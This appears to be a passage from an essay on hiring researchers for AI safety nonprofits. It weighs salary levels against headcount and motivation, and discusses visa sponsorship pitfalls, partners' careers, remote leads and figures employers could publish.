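Funders can also fund researchers to work where they already live. The São Paulo professor's 18-month project would cost about $250,000, so a funder could support five such projects for the price of the Berkeley post. Five projects in one city would do much to establish a regional centre, but professors in five different cities would each still lack colleagues.

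### The dispute over nonprofit pay

Stefan Schubert argues in *Remuneration in effective altruism* for paying well at charities in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to help others and has supported much AI safety work. He thinks the gains in recruitment and motivation outweigh the cost, and that funders should pay extra for the jobs that matter most. A reader of his post replied that low salaries, which some people defend as a test of commitment, also turn away committed people with dependants, medical bills or student loans.

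However, higher pay means fewer posts. A nonprofit with $3 million for salaries can employ fifteen researchers at $200,000 or eleven at $260,000. Seema Jayachandran's *Offering higher salaries than social-sector peers* describes two charities that each wanted to hire someone from a better-paid job at a large funder or charity evaluator. Neither could match the salary, because the newcomer would then have earned more than their supervisor and the charity would have had to raise many other people's pay. At the nonprofit with fifteen researchers, raising one salary by $60,000 could mean raising all of them, at a total of $900,000 a year. A one-off relocation payment is much easier to offer, because it doesn't change the pay scale.

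Good pay also helps an employer keep its staff, but Jayachandran worries that some will stay in a well-paid job when they could do more good elsewhere. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that the organization had started offering modest severance to people who leave voluntarily, and that several colleagues had moved to lower-paid jobs at other nonprofits over the past year.

Ian Liddell-Grainger thinks that jobs in effective altruism may be "too good a deal", because many applicants would take them for either the better pay or the greater impact alone. He concedes that this is less true of technical AI safety researchers. When the head of a small charity asked Schubert for evidence that high salaries attract new people rather than just moving the best candidates between charities, Schubert acknowledged that he had only anecdotes.

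High salaries may also put off donors. In *Salary sacrifices are donations let's treat them as such*, one donor wrote that a charity executive's salary of $227,461 "just doesn't inspire me at all". If many small donors feel this way, a nonprofit that pays well will depend on a few large ones, and may have to lay off staff when one of them withdraws. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* that scientific institutions should build collaborative, mission-driven structures and stop chasing stars with enormous salaries. Their argument has little bearing on whether a nonprofit should raise an offer from $190,000 to $220,000.

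Two field experiments give better evidence on who applies, though neither involved scientists. In 2011, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi advertised public-sector jobs in Mexico at two randomly assigned salaries, one a third higher than the other. The higher salary attracted more capable applicants who were no less motivated by public service, and made people more likely to accept jobs, even in unattractive places. In Uganda, Erika Deserranno varied what applicants for a new health job expected to earn. Higher expected earnings brought in more applicants but discouraged the most socially motivated ones, who tended to stay longer and perform better.

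The Ugandan applicants knew little about the job and seem to have taken high pay as a sign that the work did less for the community. A professor who has never heard of METR might react similarly, although she can read its research before deciding. The Mexican result is more encouraging for employers that need people to move.

Raising pay makes most sense when it would change a family's decision. The Amsterdam family needs $220,000 to break even in Berkeley if the partner can work, so raising an offer from $190,000 to $220,000 could determine whether they move. Adding the same $30,000 to an offer of $350,000 probably wouldn't affect their decision.

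### How these measures fail

Employers can harm candidates by promising sponsorship before taking legal advice. Suppose a new nonprofit that mostly runs courses offers the São Paulo professor a job and tells her it can file an H-1B petition at any time. She resigns from her university. The nonprofit's lawyer then finds that it probably isn't cap-exempt, so she has to go through the annual selection and may not get a visa. The nonprofit should have asked the lawyer before making the offer, and she should have kept her post until she had the visa.

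A generous stipend can fail to attract a researcher if the employer does nothing for the partner's career. If the Amsterdam professor's partner can't work in Berkeley, the family loses about $153,000 over three years, nearly four times its moving costs. METR's and Apollo's published benefits include long parental leave and medical insurance, but no help with a partner's job. An employer could pay for an early green-card petition or for the partner to requalify, or choose a visa that lets the partner work. Few nonprofits are large enough to employ a careers adviser for partners, but several in the same building could share one.

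Remote posts disappoint senior researchers when the people in the office make the decisions. If colleagues in Berkeley choose the next project over dinner, a research lead in São Paulo hears about it the next morning and spends the year on somebody else's plan. Employers can reduce this risk by making important decisions in writing or during shared working hours. They can also give a remote lead a whole project, with its own budget and staff.

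### What to publish each year

An employer could add a few figures to its annual report that would show whether its measures work.

| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Senior offers that required a move, and how many of those people started | Whether candidates get through the hurdles |
| Median months from acceptance to first day | Delays from visas and notice periods |
| Share of families' moving and visa costs that the employer paid | Whether stipends are large enough |
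| Partners who wanted a job, and how many had one after a year | Whether the move worked for the household |
| Senior hires still in post after two years | Whether people regret moving |
| Remote researchers' share of staff and of project leads | Whether distance costs them influence |
| Staff's previous and next employers, with the change in pay | Whether higher pay brings in new people |

The last row follows a suggestion by Jayachandran, who wants large employers to report where their staff came from and where they went.

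An obvious figure, such as the number of visas an employer sponsored, would mislead because it includes people who would have come anyway. An employer would learn more by asking new staff which parts of the offer they could have done without. A nonprofit that hires two senior people a year can't publish their answers without identifying them, which is another reason to pool records with other employers.
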